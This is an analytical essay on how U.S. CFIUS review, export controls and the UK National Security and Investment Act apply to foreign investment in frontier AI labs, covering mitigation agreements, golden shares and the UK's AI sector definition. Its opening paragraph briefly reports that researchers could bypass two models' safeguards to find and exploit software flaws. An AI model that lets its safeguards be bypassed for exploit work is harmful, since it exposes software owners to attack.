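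For 18 days in June 2026, two of Anthropic's models may have qualified by another route. On June 12, Commerce sent the company a letter requiring it to get a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreigner access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Officials had heard that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreigners from other users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On June 26, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5.

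The letter relied partly on section 1758, which is cited in CFIUS's definition of critical technologies. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also describes the action as a use of emerging technology powers. This is the best argument that the models became critical technologies on June 12. The action's other legal basis, a rule against exports for foreign military intelligence, would not have made them critical technologies, because it restricts certain uses and users without adding an item to the control list.

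There are also reasons to doubt it. Under the statute, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* in the U.S. Code, several agencies identify such technologies together, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's models went through that process. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer has probably not received an export. That objection is stronger for Anthropic's customers than for CFIUS, because the CFIUS test concerns a license to export the technology to the investor. The essay accepts that access to the weights would probably be a release of technology.

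No court needs to settle this question for future deals, because Commerce withdrew the controls in a letter of June 30 and a license is no longer required (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). At most, the episode affected deals signed between June 12 and June 30, since the lists that apply to a deal are those in force when the parties sign.

Commerce could quickly make models a critical technology again. Mayer Brown suggests that it could place them in 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for emerging items awaiting a permanent classification. Controls in that category last a year unless Commerce extends them. Because these are regional stability controls, a listing would bring the models' developers within CFIUS's definition, and could make filing compulsory for a small foreign stake with an observer seat, without any change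 to CFIUS's rules.

A lab may also qualify because of technology other than its models. A lab that designs advanced chips may be developing a critical technology, but buying them is not enough. The November rule requires licenses to export advanced chips to a group of countries including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Some encryption software is also on the control list, but its developer can often use the encryption carve-out to avoid a compulsory filing. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) advises companies to check export classifications early in any deal with a foreign investor.

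### The sensitive data route

A lab with a popular chatbot is very likely a TID US business because of its users' data, even if it has no critical technology. The Treasury's rules cover several categories of identifiable data, including data about health conditions and data that could reveal financial distress. A company generally qualifies if it holds such data on more than a million people, or on any number of people if it tailors its products to US security agencies or their staff.

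Conversations with a chatbot often contain sensitive personal details, and the lab can often link them to an account. The rules' health category fits these conversations better than the category for private messages, which covers messages between users of a service built mainly for communication and so probably excludes conversations with a model. Because reviews are confidential, nobody outside the process can cite a ruling that a particular lab qualifies.

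The data route has a gap, however. Under the Treasury's definition, access to technical information can turn a small stake into a covered investment only if the information concerns critical technology or critical infrastructure. If a lab is a TID US business only because of its data, private briefings on how it trains its models may not count. A foreign shareholder with 2 percent could then learn some of the lab's most valuable methods without making a covered investment, if it had no place on the board and no say over user data. The same briefings would have counted while Commerce's control on model weights was in force.

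### Three stakes in one lab

Suppose a fund wholly owned by a Gulf state wants to invest directly in a frontier lab in December 2026. The lab holds health data on millions of Americans but has no critical technology.

| Stake | Can CFIUS review it? | Is filing compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent, no special rights | No | No |
| 2 percent and a board observer seat | Yes, as a covered investment | No |
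| 25 percent of the votes | Almost certainly | Yes, if CFIUS can review it |

The fund's 2 percent stake in the lab gives it neither control nor any of the three rights that would make the purchase a covered investment. The price makes no difference, even if the stake costs $10 billion. CFIUS could act if the fund later obtained an observer seat, or if the purchase concealed an arrangement to evade review.

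The observer seat brings the same 2 percent stake under CFIUS's authority. The parties do not have to file, because the fund is buying far less than 25 percent of the votes and the lab has no technology that meets the export license test. They might file anyway to obtain safe harbor. If the lab designed a chip that it needed a license to export to the fund's country, they would have to file.

A holder of 25 percent of the votes would normally expect at least one board seat, and CFIUS has found control at much lower levels. With a board seat or control, the filing is compulsory, because the fund has reached the 25 percent threshold and its government owns more than 49 percent of it. The purchase might not be a covered transaction, but only if the fund had made a binding promise to remain passive, it had no board seat or other special rights, and the founders firmly controlled the company.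 In that case the government ownership test would not apply, since it covers only covered transactions.

The share class and the type of fund could also change the result. A quarter of the lab's shares would not be a substantial interest if those shares carried no votes, however much the fund paid. The government ownership test would not apply if the state put the same money into a fund run by an independent private general partner. If that general partner were American and gave the state no role on the lab's board, no access to its secrets and no part in its decisions, the state's indirect stake would usually not be a covered investment.

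### How CFIUS finds unfiled deals

When parties do not file, CFIUS has to find the deal itself. Its staff look for these non-notified transactions in news reports, commercial databases, classified intelligence, tips from the public, and referrals from other agencies and Congress. In 2025 they identified thousands of possible cases and investigated 90 to decide which deserved a formal inquiry. The Treasury opened 62 inquiries and requested nine filings. In two other cases, the parties filed after CFIUS contacted them but before it made a formal request.

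These figures do not show how many risky deals CFIUS missed. Many of the thousands were probably harmless or outside its authority, and the staff may have been right to drop them quickly. But if "thousands" means at least 2,000, they investigated fewer than one in twenty. A small stake with an observer seat, bought through several holding companies, is much easier to overlook than a large investment in a well-known lab, which would make the news, and the Jupiter purchase went unnoticed for four years.

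Swift and Soh argue that hidden ownership is a bigger problem than slow reviews. A foreign buyer can set up an American company without publicly naming its real owners, and CFIUS may never learn that a foreigner is involved. They also point out that CFIUS generally cannot review a foreigner who starts an American business instead of buying into one. A foreign state could therefore fund a new AI lab in California from the beginning without a review, unless the site fell under CFIUS's real estate rules.

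Parties can be fined for failing to make a compulsory filing, but not for skipping a voluntary one. The 2020 rules set the maximum penalty at $250,000 or the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and in late 2024 the Treasury raised the fixed amount to $5 million. The penalty for a $10 billion stake in a frontier lab could therefore reach $10 billion, though CFIUS can impose much less or nothing. In 2025 it made two formal findings that parties had broken the compulsory filing rules, and it was still investigating other possible violations that companies had self-reported.

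## Mitigation agreements, proxy boards and the golden share

CFIUS can clear a risky deal under a mitigation agreement, a contract in which the parties accept security conditions. These conditions range from posting a notice on a company's website to stripping the foreign owner of nearly all its voting rights.

### How an agreement comes about

President Ford created CFIUS through Executive Order 11858. The order, as amended by later presidents, now sets out the procedure for imposing conditions on a transaction, and its text is in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*. An agency that wants conditions must first give the committee a written statement of the risk, covering threat, vulnerability and consequence, and of the measures it considers reasonably necessary. If the committee approves, a lead agency negotiates with the parties.

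According to its website, CFIUS must also be satisfied that the measures will resolve the risk and that officials can verify and enforce them. A lab's general pledge to "protect its technology" would probably fail this test, because no inspector could tell whether the lab had kept it. A rule that only listed people may open certain files is much easier to check.

The executive order bars agencies from tying their other dealings with a company to how they use their CFIUS powers. The Defense Department, for example, may not promise to treat a lab's foreign investor leniently in return for a cheaper contract.

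A mitigation agreement can bind the investor, the American company or both. Seven agencies signed the agreements under which CFIUS cleared deals in 2025. The Treasury and at least one other agency monitor each agreement. For smaller risks, CFIUS may accept a shorter letter of assurance. It can also impose conditions without the parties' consent, including temporary ones while it reviews a deal that has already closed.

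A party that materially breaches a mitigation agreement can lose its safe harbor. CFIUS can also seek a court injunction or require the party to file its future covered transactions for up to five years. The fine for breaking a material term can reach the full value of the transaction, as it can for missing a compulsory filing, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026*.

Many agreements have no end date. The law firm Freshfields' *After the mitigation boom* (2025) calls some of them "zombie" agreements, which cost investors money and take up officials' time long after their purpose has faded. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office found that CFIUS had no documented committee-wide process for checking whether old agreements were still relevant. CFIUS had 246 active agreements at the end of 2023, according to the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2025). At the end of 2025 it was monitoring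 234 agreements and conditions, having terminated 23 that year. At that rate, ending the remaining 234 would take about ten years, even if CFIUS added no new ones.

### Access limits, security officers and directors

Some conditions require only disclosure. One company had promised in a letter of assurance to state on its website that it had a foreign owner. The statement was missing on two occasions, and in 2023 CFIUS fined the company $990,000.

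Access limits are more intrusive. The company may have to keep certain information from the investor, store it on a separate network, and get approval before foreign visitors arrive. CFIUS can also restrict communications between the investor and the company's staff. The investor keeps its votes and its directors under such terms, but those directors may learn less than other board members.

CFIUS often requires the company to appoint a security officer to oversee day-to-day compliance. The company pays the officer, but the officer has duties to the government. CFIUS expects security officers to act in what they reasonably believe is the national security interest of the United States, to meet officials without other company representatives present, and to report any conflict between their duties and their other roles in the company.

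Under a mitigation agreement, the government may approve a security director, who votes on the company's board, or an observer, who attends board meetings without a vote. Some companies must also set up a security committee of the board. A security director can object to a risky plan before the company carries it out, whereas an auditor may discover it a year later.

The Defense Department has a more standardized set of measures for contractors that hold classified information. Its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies them whether or not a contractor has been through a CFIUS review. In one example from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a British investor has 10 percent of the votes and no right to appoint a director, and the company's board may only need to pass a resolution excluding the investor from classified information. If a Danish company has 25 percent and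 can appoint a director, DCSA may require a security control agreement, with a security committee and at least one American outside director.

A foreign owner that effectively controls a contractor may need a special security agreement. Under the agreement, the owner can appoint one or two directors, who have a direct voice in running the business but no unauthorized access to classified information. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014) requires the outside directors to outnumber the owner's directors. The contractor may also need a separate government decision before it sees the most sensitive categories of information, such as top secret material.

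### Proxy boards, voting trusts and divestment

A proxy board takes much more control from the owner. Under DCSA's rules, three American citizens become directors of the company and exercise the foreign owner's voting rights. They must live in the United States, qualify for security clearances, and have no previous involvement with the company or its owner. DCSA must approve them.

The owner loses the power to elect directors, and with it the power to choose managers and direct the business. Only the proxy holders may elect the other board members. According to FindLaw's *Foreign Acquisitions of Defense Contractors*, the owner cannot make routine business visits and sees little beyond basic financial data. The company must also be able to operate independently of the owner.

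The owner keeps its shares, and the proxy holders need its approval for five kinds of decision:

- selling the company's assets or a substantial part of them
- pledging or mortgaging the company's stock
- merging, consolidating or reorganizing the company
- dissolving the company
- filing for bankruptcy

These exceptions protect the value of the investment. The owner can stop the proxy holders from selling the company cheaply, but it cannot tell them which products to develop or which customers to serve.

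A voting trust is almost identical to a proxy agreement, except that the owner also transfers legal title in the company to the trustees. Under DCSA's rules, both expire after five years, as a special security agreement does. CFIUS can require a proxy holder or voting trustee in its own agreements when it wants the investor to be completely passive, and it can adapt the terms to the deal.

If no set of conditions is adequate, the investor may have to sell. CFIUS can write the sale into an agreement, with a deadline and safeguards until the sale closes. In 2023 it fined one party $200,000 and another $100,000 for missing such deadlines.

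### Terms for an AI lab

CFIUS's annual report lists the kinds of terms it used in 2025, and many of them could apply to a frontier lab.

An agreement could forbid the lab to share its model weights with the investor and allow only named employees to access them. An outside auditor could compare the access logs with the list of names. Because a lab releases new models often and also stores partly trained versions, the agreement would have to define the protected weights by type. If it protected only one named model, it might cover little of value a year later. It would also have to specify whether the investor may use the finished model as an ordinary customer.

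Training data can include users' conversations as well as material the lab has bought or commissioned. CFIUS could bar the investor's staff from accessing any of it and require the lab to get the government's agreement before moving it to new storage. It could also require a check on outside contractors before they see the data.

**Staff access.** An investor may want to send its engineers to a lab to learn how the lab trains its models. CFIUS could require a security officer to approve each visit and could bar the investor's employees from research posts. These conditions are easier to apply than a rule based on nationality, such as the one that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026.

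CFIUS can require a company to keep certain facilities and operations in the United States. For an AI lab, that could mean training its models or storing their weights only there. An investor who is paying partly to bring a data center to its own country might then lose interest. A compromise might let a foreign site run finished models but not train them, although American inspectors would find a site abroad harder to check.

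**Supply to the government.** Some companies promised in 2025 to keep supplying federal agencies for a set period and to consult officials before certain business decisions. An AI lab might have to keep an old model running for a military customer or give notice before changing its terms of use. Such promises restrict the lab more than the investor. They are also hard to justify when the investor holds only a small stake, which gives it little power to cut off supply.

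CFIUS can also require an investor to get its approval before acquiring more shares or rights. This could be the most useful term for a lab that raises money every few months, since an investor might start with a small stake and ask for a board seat in the next round.

A proxy board would make sense mainly if a foreign company owned most of a lab. A lab can limit a minority investor's control in much the same way by selling it shares that carry almost no votes, like Anthropic's Class N stock. Limits on access to technical information would still matter because an investor without votes can receive technical briefings.

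The Defense Department may soon review who owns AI labs outside the CFIUS process. On May 7, 2026, it proposed to extend its review of foreign ownership to contractors that do no classified work, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. A lab that sells an ordinary AI service to the military could then face questions about its investors, even if none of them have bought new shares.

### What CFIUS did in 2025

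Of the 25 notices from 2025 that led to mitigation measures or conditions, CFIUS cleared 15 (about 7 percent of all notices that year) after signing agreements. The others included deals that the parties abandoned under conditions, deals that needed temporary protection during the review, and two that the president prohibited.

CFIUS let parties withdraw 61 notices, 58 of them after the investigation had begun. In most cases it had already told the parties that the deal posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's terms. The parties refiled 51 notices. In seven other cases they abandoned the deal because CFIUS could not find adequate conditions or because they refused the ones it proposed. The remaining three deals failed for commercial reasons.

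Mitigation has become less common since 2022. The law firm Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* counts 41 transactions that required it in 2022 and 35 in 2023. The broader total, which includes temporary measures and abandoned deals, was 25 in both 2024 and 2025.

These figures cannot show how much influence CFIUS has over AI companies. They do not separate AI labs from other businesses, and they count a website notice and a proxy board equally. They also count filings with CFIUS rather than deals, so a deal that the parties withdraw and refile appears more than once. They omit investors that gave up a board seat before signing because their lawyers expected trouble with CFIUS, although CFIUS may have influenced such a deal more than a deal it formally reviewed.

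The figures also do not show whether the conditions work. Officials made 40 site visits in 2025, interviewing staff, inspecting records and testing access controls. Even if each visit was to a different company, they covered only about one agreement in six. Officials also rely on audits and company reports, so they may still have closely supervised companies they did not visit. The number of inspections had fallen, however, and the legal news service MLex (2026) notes that this could mean less scrutiny.

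### T-Mobile and the record of penalties

CFIUS lists nine penalties from 2018 to 2024, worth about $91 million in total. T-Mobile US, whose majority owner is the German company Deutsche Telekom, paid $60 million of that in 2024. It had signed an agreement with CFIUS in 2018 so that it could merge with its rival Sprint. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and had been slow to report some of the incidents, and that this had harmed national security.

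According to Insurance Journal (2024), T-Mobile blamed technical problems during its merger with Sprint, and the penalty was the largest CFIUS had ever imposed. The case shows that CFIUS will punish a large company with an owner from an allied country, even when it does not accuse that owner of spying. But the fine was only about a quarter of one percent of Sprint's $23 billion price, and it came three years after the violations ended. CFIUS also says that the late reports delayed its own investigation, so it relied partly on T-Mobile's reporting to supervise the company.

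Another case from 2024 shows that a security committee can stop functioning when shareholders remove directors. A company's majority shareholders arranged the removal of all its independent directors, which left it without a security director or a working security committee. CFIUS fined the company $8.5 million in a settlement that also covered possible transfers of intellectual property to outsiders. In a third case that year, companies failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary as they had promised. They agreed to pay up to $18 million, and the foreign buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary.

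Many violations bring no fine. Instead, CFIUS may send a letter recording the violation, usually for a first, accidental breach with little potential for harm. One company received such a letter after failing to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property. At an AI lab, a similar lapse could let someone copy the model weights, which later enforcement could not undo.

### The policy against open-ended agreements

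On February 21, 2025, the White House issued the America First Investment Policy, which criticized "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements and promised faster reviews for investors from allied countries. It said parties should generally carry out concrete actions within a set period instead of accepting permanent duties. Dechert describes the policy's goal more narrowly, as ending the use of open-ended agreements for investments from countries that the United States considers adversaries.

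Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* points out that the decline in mitigation began before the policy, so the policy did not cause it. CFIUS ended 23 agreements in 2025, compared with 25 in 2024 and eight in 2021, so the policy did not lead to a surge in terminations either.

Time limits on mitigation agreements work best for risks that a company can remove in one step. A company can sell a sensitive division or move a database within six months, and officials can confirm that it has done so. But an AI lab produces new secrets for as long as it trains models. If its investor keeps a board seat, a promise to withhold technical information from the investor protects those secrets only while it is in force. CFIUS could avoid this by requiring the investor to give up the seat at the start, though some would then decline to invest.

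### The golden share in U.S. Steel

Four months after the policy appeared, the same administration approved Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel on terms with no end date. Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, had announced the deal in December 2023. CFIUS referred the case to President Biden a year later, and he prohibited the purchase in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the deal in June. Nippon Steel completed the purchase on June 18 for nearly $15 billion.

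Nippon Steel had to sign a national security agreement. Some of its terms were typical, such as requiring American citizens on the board and in management, but others concerned the business itself. Nippon Steel promised to invest $11 billion by 2028, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *A New Paradigm for CFIUS* (2025). It also promised not to close plants or lay off workers because of the purchase, and not to import steel slabs that would compete with the blast furnaces in Pennsylvania and Indiana, as Fortune (2025) reported. The companies have not released the full agreement.

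U.S. Steel also issued a single "Class G" preferred share to the government. This is the golden share, a special share that gives its holder consent rights over named company decisions. The law firm Weil's lawyers Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025), in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, list the rights that U.S. Steel disclosed. The government may appoint one director, and the company needs the consent of the president or his designee before it can:

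- reduce the investment that it promised in the agreement
- change its name or headquarters
- move its legal home outside the United States
- transfer production or jobs abroad
- make a significant purchase of a competing American business
- take certain decisions on closing or idling plants, trade, labor and foreign supplies

US Steel's charter also requires consent for mergers, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. Trump personally holds the consent rights while he is president, and they then pass to the Commerce and Treasury departments. Any action the company takes without the required consent is void. This is a stronger remedy than a fine because the government does not have to wait for harm and then prove a violation.

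In November 2025, Trump used the golden share to appoint William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the consent rights, and David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director. U.S. Steel had said the director's seat was for an independent director, but Shapiro works for the government, though he may be independent of Nippon Steel.

Most CFIUS agreements restrict what a foreign owner can see or do. The golden share in U.S. Steel goes further because it gives the president a veto over ordinary business decisions at the company. The veto does not cover the other operations of U.S. Steel's owner, Nippon Steel.

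Cooley and colleagues believe this was the first time CFIUS had required a permanent golden share. They add that nothing prevents CFIUS from requiring another one in an ordinary agreement, without a presidential order. They note that no president had previously reopened a review that a predecessor had closed. Trump did so under a standard clause in Biden's order that reserved the power to issue further orders. His own order contains the same clause, so a later president could change the terms again.

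### Whether the terms go beyond national security

O'Melveny's lawyers object that CFIUS has authority only over national security risks. Some other countries let officials review investments for their effect on the "national interest" or "economic security," but American law does not. The lawyers say an investment target and a veto over moving jobs abroad are arguably economic policy. They also say politics has increasingly affected CFIUS decisions under both parties, noting that Pennsylvania is a swing state and that both main presidential candidates opposed the deal in 2024. Courts cannot review the merits of a decision, so a company that finds the terms excessive has few options besides accepting them or losing the deal.

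David Plotinsky, a lawyer who once led the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that it was "not normal" for the government to get shares in companies it reviews. Golden shares are more common in Europe, where Britain introduced them in the 1980s to keep some control over companies it was privatizing. The European Court of Justice later found several illegal because they restricted the movement of capital without justification.

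The government answers that steel production is itself a matter of national security. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) wrote that American security depends on the company's continued operation and that the golden share lets the president ensure that its American plants keep running. The law gives this argument some support, since it does not define national security precisely and its list of factors includes the domestic production needed for defense. Biden's 2022 executive order added the resilience of supply chains, including some outside the defense industry.

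This answer is persuasive for the vetoes on closing plants and moving production abroad. A foreign owner that shut American furnaces could reduce the supply of steel in a war, and a promise to keep them open addresses that risk. The answer is much weaker for the veto on changing the company's name, since a plant under another name would make the same steel. It also doesn't explain why the veto should belong to Trump personally before it passes to government departments.

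The same reasoning could apply to a frontier lab. Biden's order lists AI among the technologies fundamental to supply chains and American technological leadership. CFIUS could argue that a foreign owner might move a lab's research abroad or stop serving the military, and could ask for a veto over either decision, but only if a covered transaction created those risks. U.S. Steel had said it needed a new owner's money to maintain its existing operations. A lab that can raise the same sum from American investors could instead refuse the veto and drop the foreign investor.

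## From 2021: the UK call-in power and allied screening laws

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets a single minister review a purchase, attach conditions to it or prohibit it. Because the Act covers British buyers as well as foreign ones, a British AI lab cannot stay outside the minister's authority by raising money only from domestic investors, as an American lab can with CFIUS.

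Before the Act, ministers rarely stopped takeovers on national security grounds, and could do so only through merger law, which left out most small companies. The Act's main powers took effect on January 4, 2022. They also cover deals completed since November 12, 2020, the day after the government introduced the bill, so buyers could not avoid them by rushing to finish a deal before the bill became law.

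### Deals that the buyer must notify

In 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, a buyer must notify the government and get approval before completing a purchase if its holding of a company's shares or votes would rise above 25 or 50 percent or reach 75 percent. It also needs approval if the purchase would give it enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution governing the company's affairs. An investor going from 20 to 26 percent must notify the government, but usually need not do so again if it later goes from 26 to 49 percent.

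The statute, as quoted in the High Court's *R (FTDI Holding Ltd) v Chancellor of Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), measures a shareholding by nominal value, the face value in the company's documents. A fund that bought 30 percent of a British lab's share capital would have to notify the government even if its shares carried no votes. The American test for government-owned investors counts only votes, so the same purchase in the United States would not meet it. A British company could make its non-voting shares count for less under the rule by giving them a lower face value.

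If the buyer completes a notifiable deal without approval, the deal is void, so it has no effect under British law. The buyer could not rely on its votes or its right to dividends. This is harsher than the American rule, under which an unfiled deal stands until the president or a settlement undoes it. The British rule may be weaker when the company being sold is foreign, because a Delaware court might still recognize a sale of Delaware shares that British law treats as void.

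The buyer can ask the government to validate a void deal. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) reports 42 such applications in the year to March 2026. Two of that year's nine final orders (decisions that block a deal or impose conditions) came from such applications.

### The call-in power

For other deals, notification is voluntary, but the minister can "call in" a deal and open a full review with or without a filing. The call-in power is much broader than the duty to notify. It covers every sector, and it applies to stakes of 25 percent or less if they let the investor materially influence the company's policy. The Act sets no minimum percentage for material influence. The government's guidance follows the approach of the competition authority, which has long said it may examine any holding of 15 percent or more, and occasionally a smaller one.

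The minister can also call in a purchase of assets. The law firm Carson McDowell's *UK Government responds to NSIA Consultation* lists the assets covered as land, movable property, and intellectual property or techniques of economic value. The Act's examples of the last category include source code, algorithms, databases and trade secrets. A buyer gains control of an asset by acquiring the right to use it, or to use it more than before, so a license can count. Model weights almost certainly qualify if the lab uses them in Britain or to serve customers there. An asset purchase never requires notification, so a company licensing its weights abroad must judge for itself whether the minister might object.

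To call in a deal, the minister must reasonably suspect that it has created or may create a risk to national security. The Act does not define national security. Under its published policy, the government considers what the target company does, who the acquirer is, and how much control the deal brings. The first two factors resemble CFIUS's vulnerability and threat, and the policy lists the degree of control separately.

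The minister can call in each acquisition only once, and must do so within six months of becoming aware of it and within five years of its completion. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer ignored a duty to notify. A lawfully acquired stake in a British AI company cannot be reviewed after five years, whereas CFIUS can review a US deal that was never filed with it at any time.

### From filing to final order

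After the government accepts a notification as complete, it has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. A call-in starts another period of 30 working days, which the minister can extend by 45. Any further extension needs the buyer's agreement. The clock stops while officials wait for information they have demanded, so reviews can last longer than these limits. For deals that ended in a final order in 2025-26, the median time from when the government received the notification to the order was 122 working days, or nearly six months, according to Clifford Chance.

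During the review, the minister can make an interim order to stop the parties from undermining the outcome, for example by handing over technology. The review ends in a final notification, which clears the deal, or a final order. To make a final order, the minister must be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that the deal has created or would create a risk, and must reasonably consider the order's terms necessary and proportionate.

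An order can require people to do or avoid particular things and can appoint someone to supervise them. *UK FDI* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, gives examples of conditions, including physical, personnel and data security and a duty to tell the government before taking certain steps. The minister imposes the terms by order, so unlike an American mitigation agreement, they do not need the parties' signatures.

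Some terms protect supply. In 2025 the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience had to keep manufacturing in Britain and supplying from there, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. A minister could similarly ask the buyer of an AI lab to promise to keep the lab's models available to British agencies.

Breaking an order is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The government can instead impose a fine of up to £10 million or 5 percent of the business's turnover, whichever is higher, and the same maximum applies to completing a notifiable deal without approval. For a large technology group, 5 percent of turnover could far exceed the price of a start-up. But the government had not yet fined anyone for failing to notify when the 2025-26 figures came out, more than four years after the law took effect. Officials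 found 42 possible offenses that year and settled for assurances that the companies would not repeat them.

Ministers must publish a notice of every final order, as the UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) explains, though they can leave out sensitive details. They don't have to publish anything about a deal before then. The law firm Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) calls the process a "black box" because officials engage little with the parties during reviews and publish no decisions other than final orders. But when Britain imposes conditions, the public learns the companies' names and the general risk, both of which CFIUS normally keeps secret.

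### One minister decides

In Britain, one cabinet minister calls in deals for review, sets conditions and prohibits purchases, while the United States divides these powers between CFIUS and the president. The Investment Security Unit, a team of civil servants, handles notifications and advises the minister.

The documents in the FTDI case, a dispute over a Scottish chip designer, show how such a decision is made. Directors from the interested departments met to agree on a recommendation, and the Treasury dissented. The unit then sent the minister a risk assessment, papers on the diplomatic and economic effects, a comparison of possible remedies, and a summary of the companies' arguments. A week later he met the officials and signed the order the same day. The Treasury's objection had no formal weight because the Act gives other departments no vote.

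Successive prime ministers have disagreed about which minister should have this power. The business secretary held it first, and it moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government, in February 2023. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, returned the investment-screening unit to an enlarged business department (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Jonathan Reynolds took charge of that department the same week (Jones, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*, 2026). White & Case expected Louise Haigh, the new Cabinet Office minister, to make the decisions, but the unit's move suggests that Reynolds will.

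A business secretary also has to attract investment, and might be slower to object to a rich fund that promises a data center. The law firm BCLP's *UK Investment Screening* (2026) reports no sign so far that the move will make reviews more lenient.

Neither country exempts deals below a certain price. The two systems differ more over small stakes with special rights. An investor with a 2 percent stake and a board observer seat at a sensitive American business comes under CFIUS's authority automatically. In Britain the minister would have to show that the investor can materially influence the company's policy, and a non-voting observer rarely can. British law is therefore weaker against an investor who wants information about a lab but not power over it, unless the investor also acquires rights to the lab's technology.

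### How the Act defines AI

The regulations that set out the 17 sectors, *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), define AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret data by automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities," and make recommendations, predictions or decisions, all toward a specific objective. These abilities include reasoning, communication, learning and planning.

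This definition covers both large language models and software that sorts job applications, so the regulations add a second test based on purpose. A company falls within the AI sector only if it researches, develops or produces AI for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cybersecurity.

A frontier lab would probably meet the second test in several ways, since its models recognize objects in pictures and find flaws in software. It could argue that it builds a general tool and that customers choose the purpose, though a lab that sells a security product would find that hard to argue. A small company whose cameras count shoppers also meets the test. The regulations do not distinguish between the two because they set no threshold for computing power or capability.

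In July 2025 the government proposed rewriting the definition to drop companies that only use off-the-shelf AI as an internal tool, and to add developers whose work creates or improves AI capabilities, speeds up computation, or produces technology that consumers cannot buy. Some of the 25 people and organizations that commented on the AI proposal thought it would still cover routine business. They suggested setting a threshold for computing power or limiting the rules on testing to sensitive work, such as safety tests of frontier models.

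The UK Government responded in *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*, published on March 12, 2026. Ministers agreed to exclude the use of licensed third-party AI, routine business use of non-consumer AI, and some routine testing and modification. They will rewrite the main condition to cover only companies that create or modify AI systems themselves, and said they would reconsider which kinds of testing matter for national security. The planned changes do not include a computing threshold.

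If the final wording follows this plan, a frontier lab will qualify because of what it builds, and the argument about general tools will be much weaker. The same package would bring all third-party data centers into the data infrastructure sector, so buying a company that houses a lab's chips could require approval even if no shares in the lab are sold. The changes need secondary legislation, which the government promised for later in 2026. In September, BCLP still described them as forthcoming, and the 2021 definition applies until they take effect.

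### The figures for 2025-26

The UK government received 1,324 notifications between April 2025 and March 2026, about 16 percent more than the year before. Of these, 1,135 were mandatory, 147 were voluntary, and 42 were requests to validate completed deals. Officials reviewed 1,220 notifications and called in 54, or 4.4 percent. They called in six more deals that nobody had notified, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026).

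Ministers made nine final orders, down from 17. Eight allowed the deal with conditions and one prohibited it. Parties withdrew from four other deals after a call-in, including one with an acquirer linked to the United Arab Emirates, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026).

AI accounted for no more than 20 percent of notifications. The three busiest sectors were defense (58 percent), military and dual-use goods (23 percent), and critical suppliers to the government (20 percent). Synthetic biology was the only mandatory sector without a call-in, so officials called in at least one deal associated with AI. Clifford Chance's list of the sectors associated with the nine final orders does not include AI, but three of the orders concerned data infrastructure, which matters to AI companies.

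The sector labels can mislead because one deal may have several, and officials may classify an AI company under defense. Goodwin suggests that the number of orders may be low because buyers now avoid risky deals, or because the law requires notification of too many harmless ones.

Britain's total is far higher than Germany's 339 filings or France's 417 in 2025, according to BCLP. The main reason is probably that Britain also counts domestic buyers. Acquirers linked to the UK featured in 72 percent of accepted notifications and in five of the nine final orders. Acquirers can have links to more than one country, so some of these were British companies with foreign owners. FTDI's buyer, for example, was a British holding company owned by Chinese funds.

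Acquirers linked to China were involved in about 2 percent of notifications (roughly 25) but 30 percent of call-ins (about 18). Even if all six of the called-in deals that had not been notified involved such acquirers, officials called in about half of the China-linked deals that were notified. The law's notification requirements are the same for all nationalities, but a buyer's links clearly affect whether officials call in a deal.

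### The Manchester license

The first deal that a minister prohibited under the Act was a technology license rather than a purchase of shares. In July 2022 the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, blocked the University of Manchester from licensing its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The sensors process an image on the same chip that captures it, so a robot or drone can react without first sending the picture to a separate computer. Kwarteng blocked the license because the technology had military as well as civilian uses and could help build capabilities that threatened Britain.

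CFIUS reviews investments in businesses, so it could not normally have reviewed an equivalent license from an American university. The US government would have had to rely on export controls, which depend on whether officials have already listed the technology. The British power does not depend on such a list, and it could apply to an AI lab that sells no shares but licenses its weights to a foreign company or contributes its code to a joint venture.

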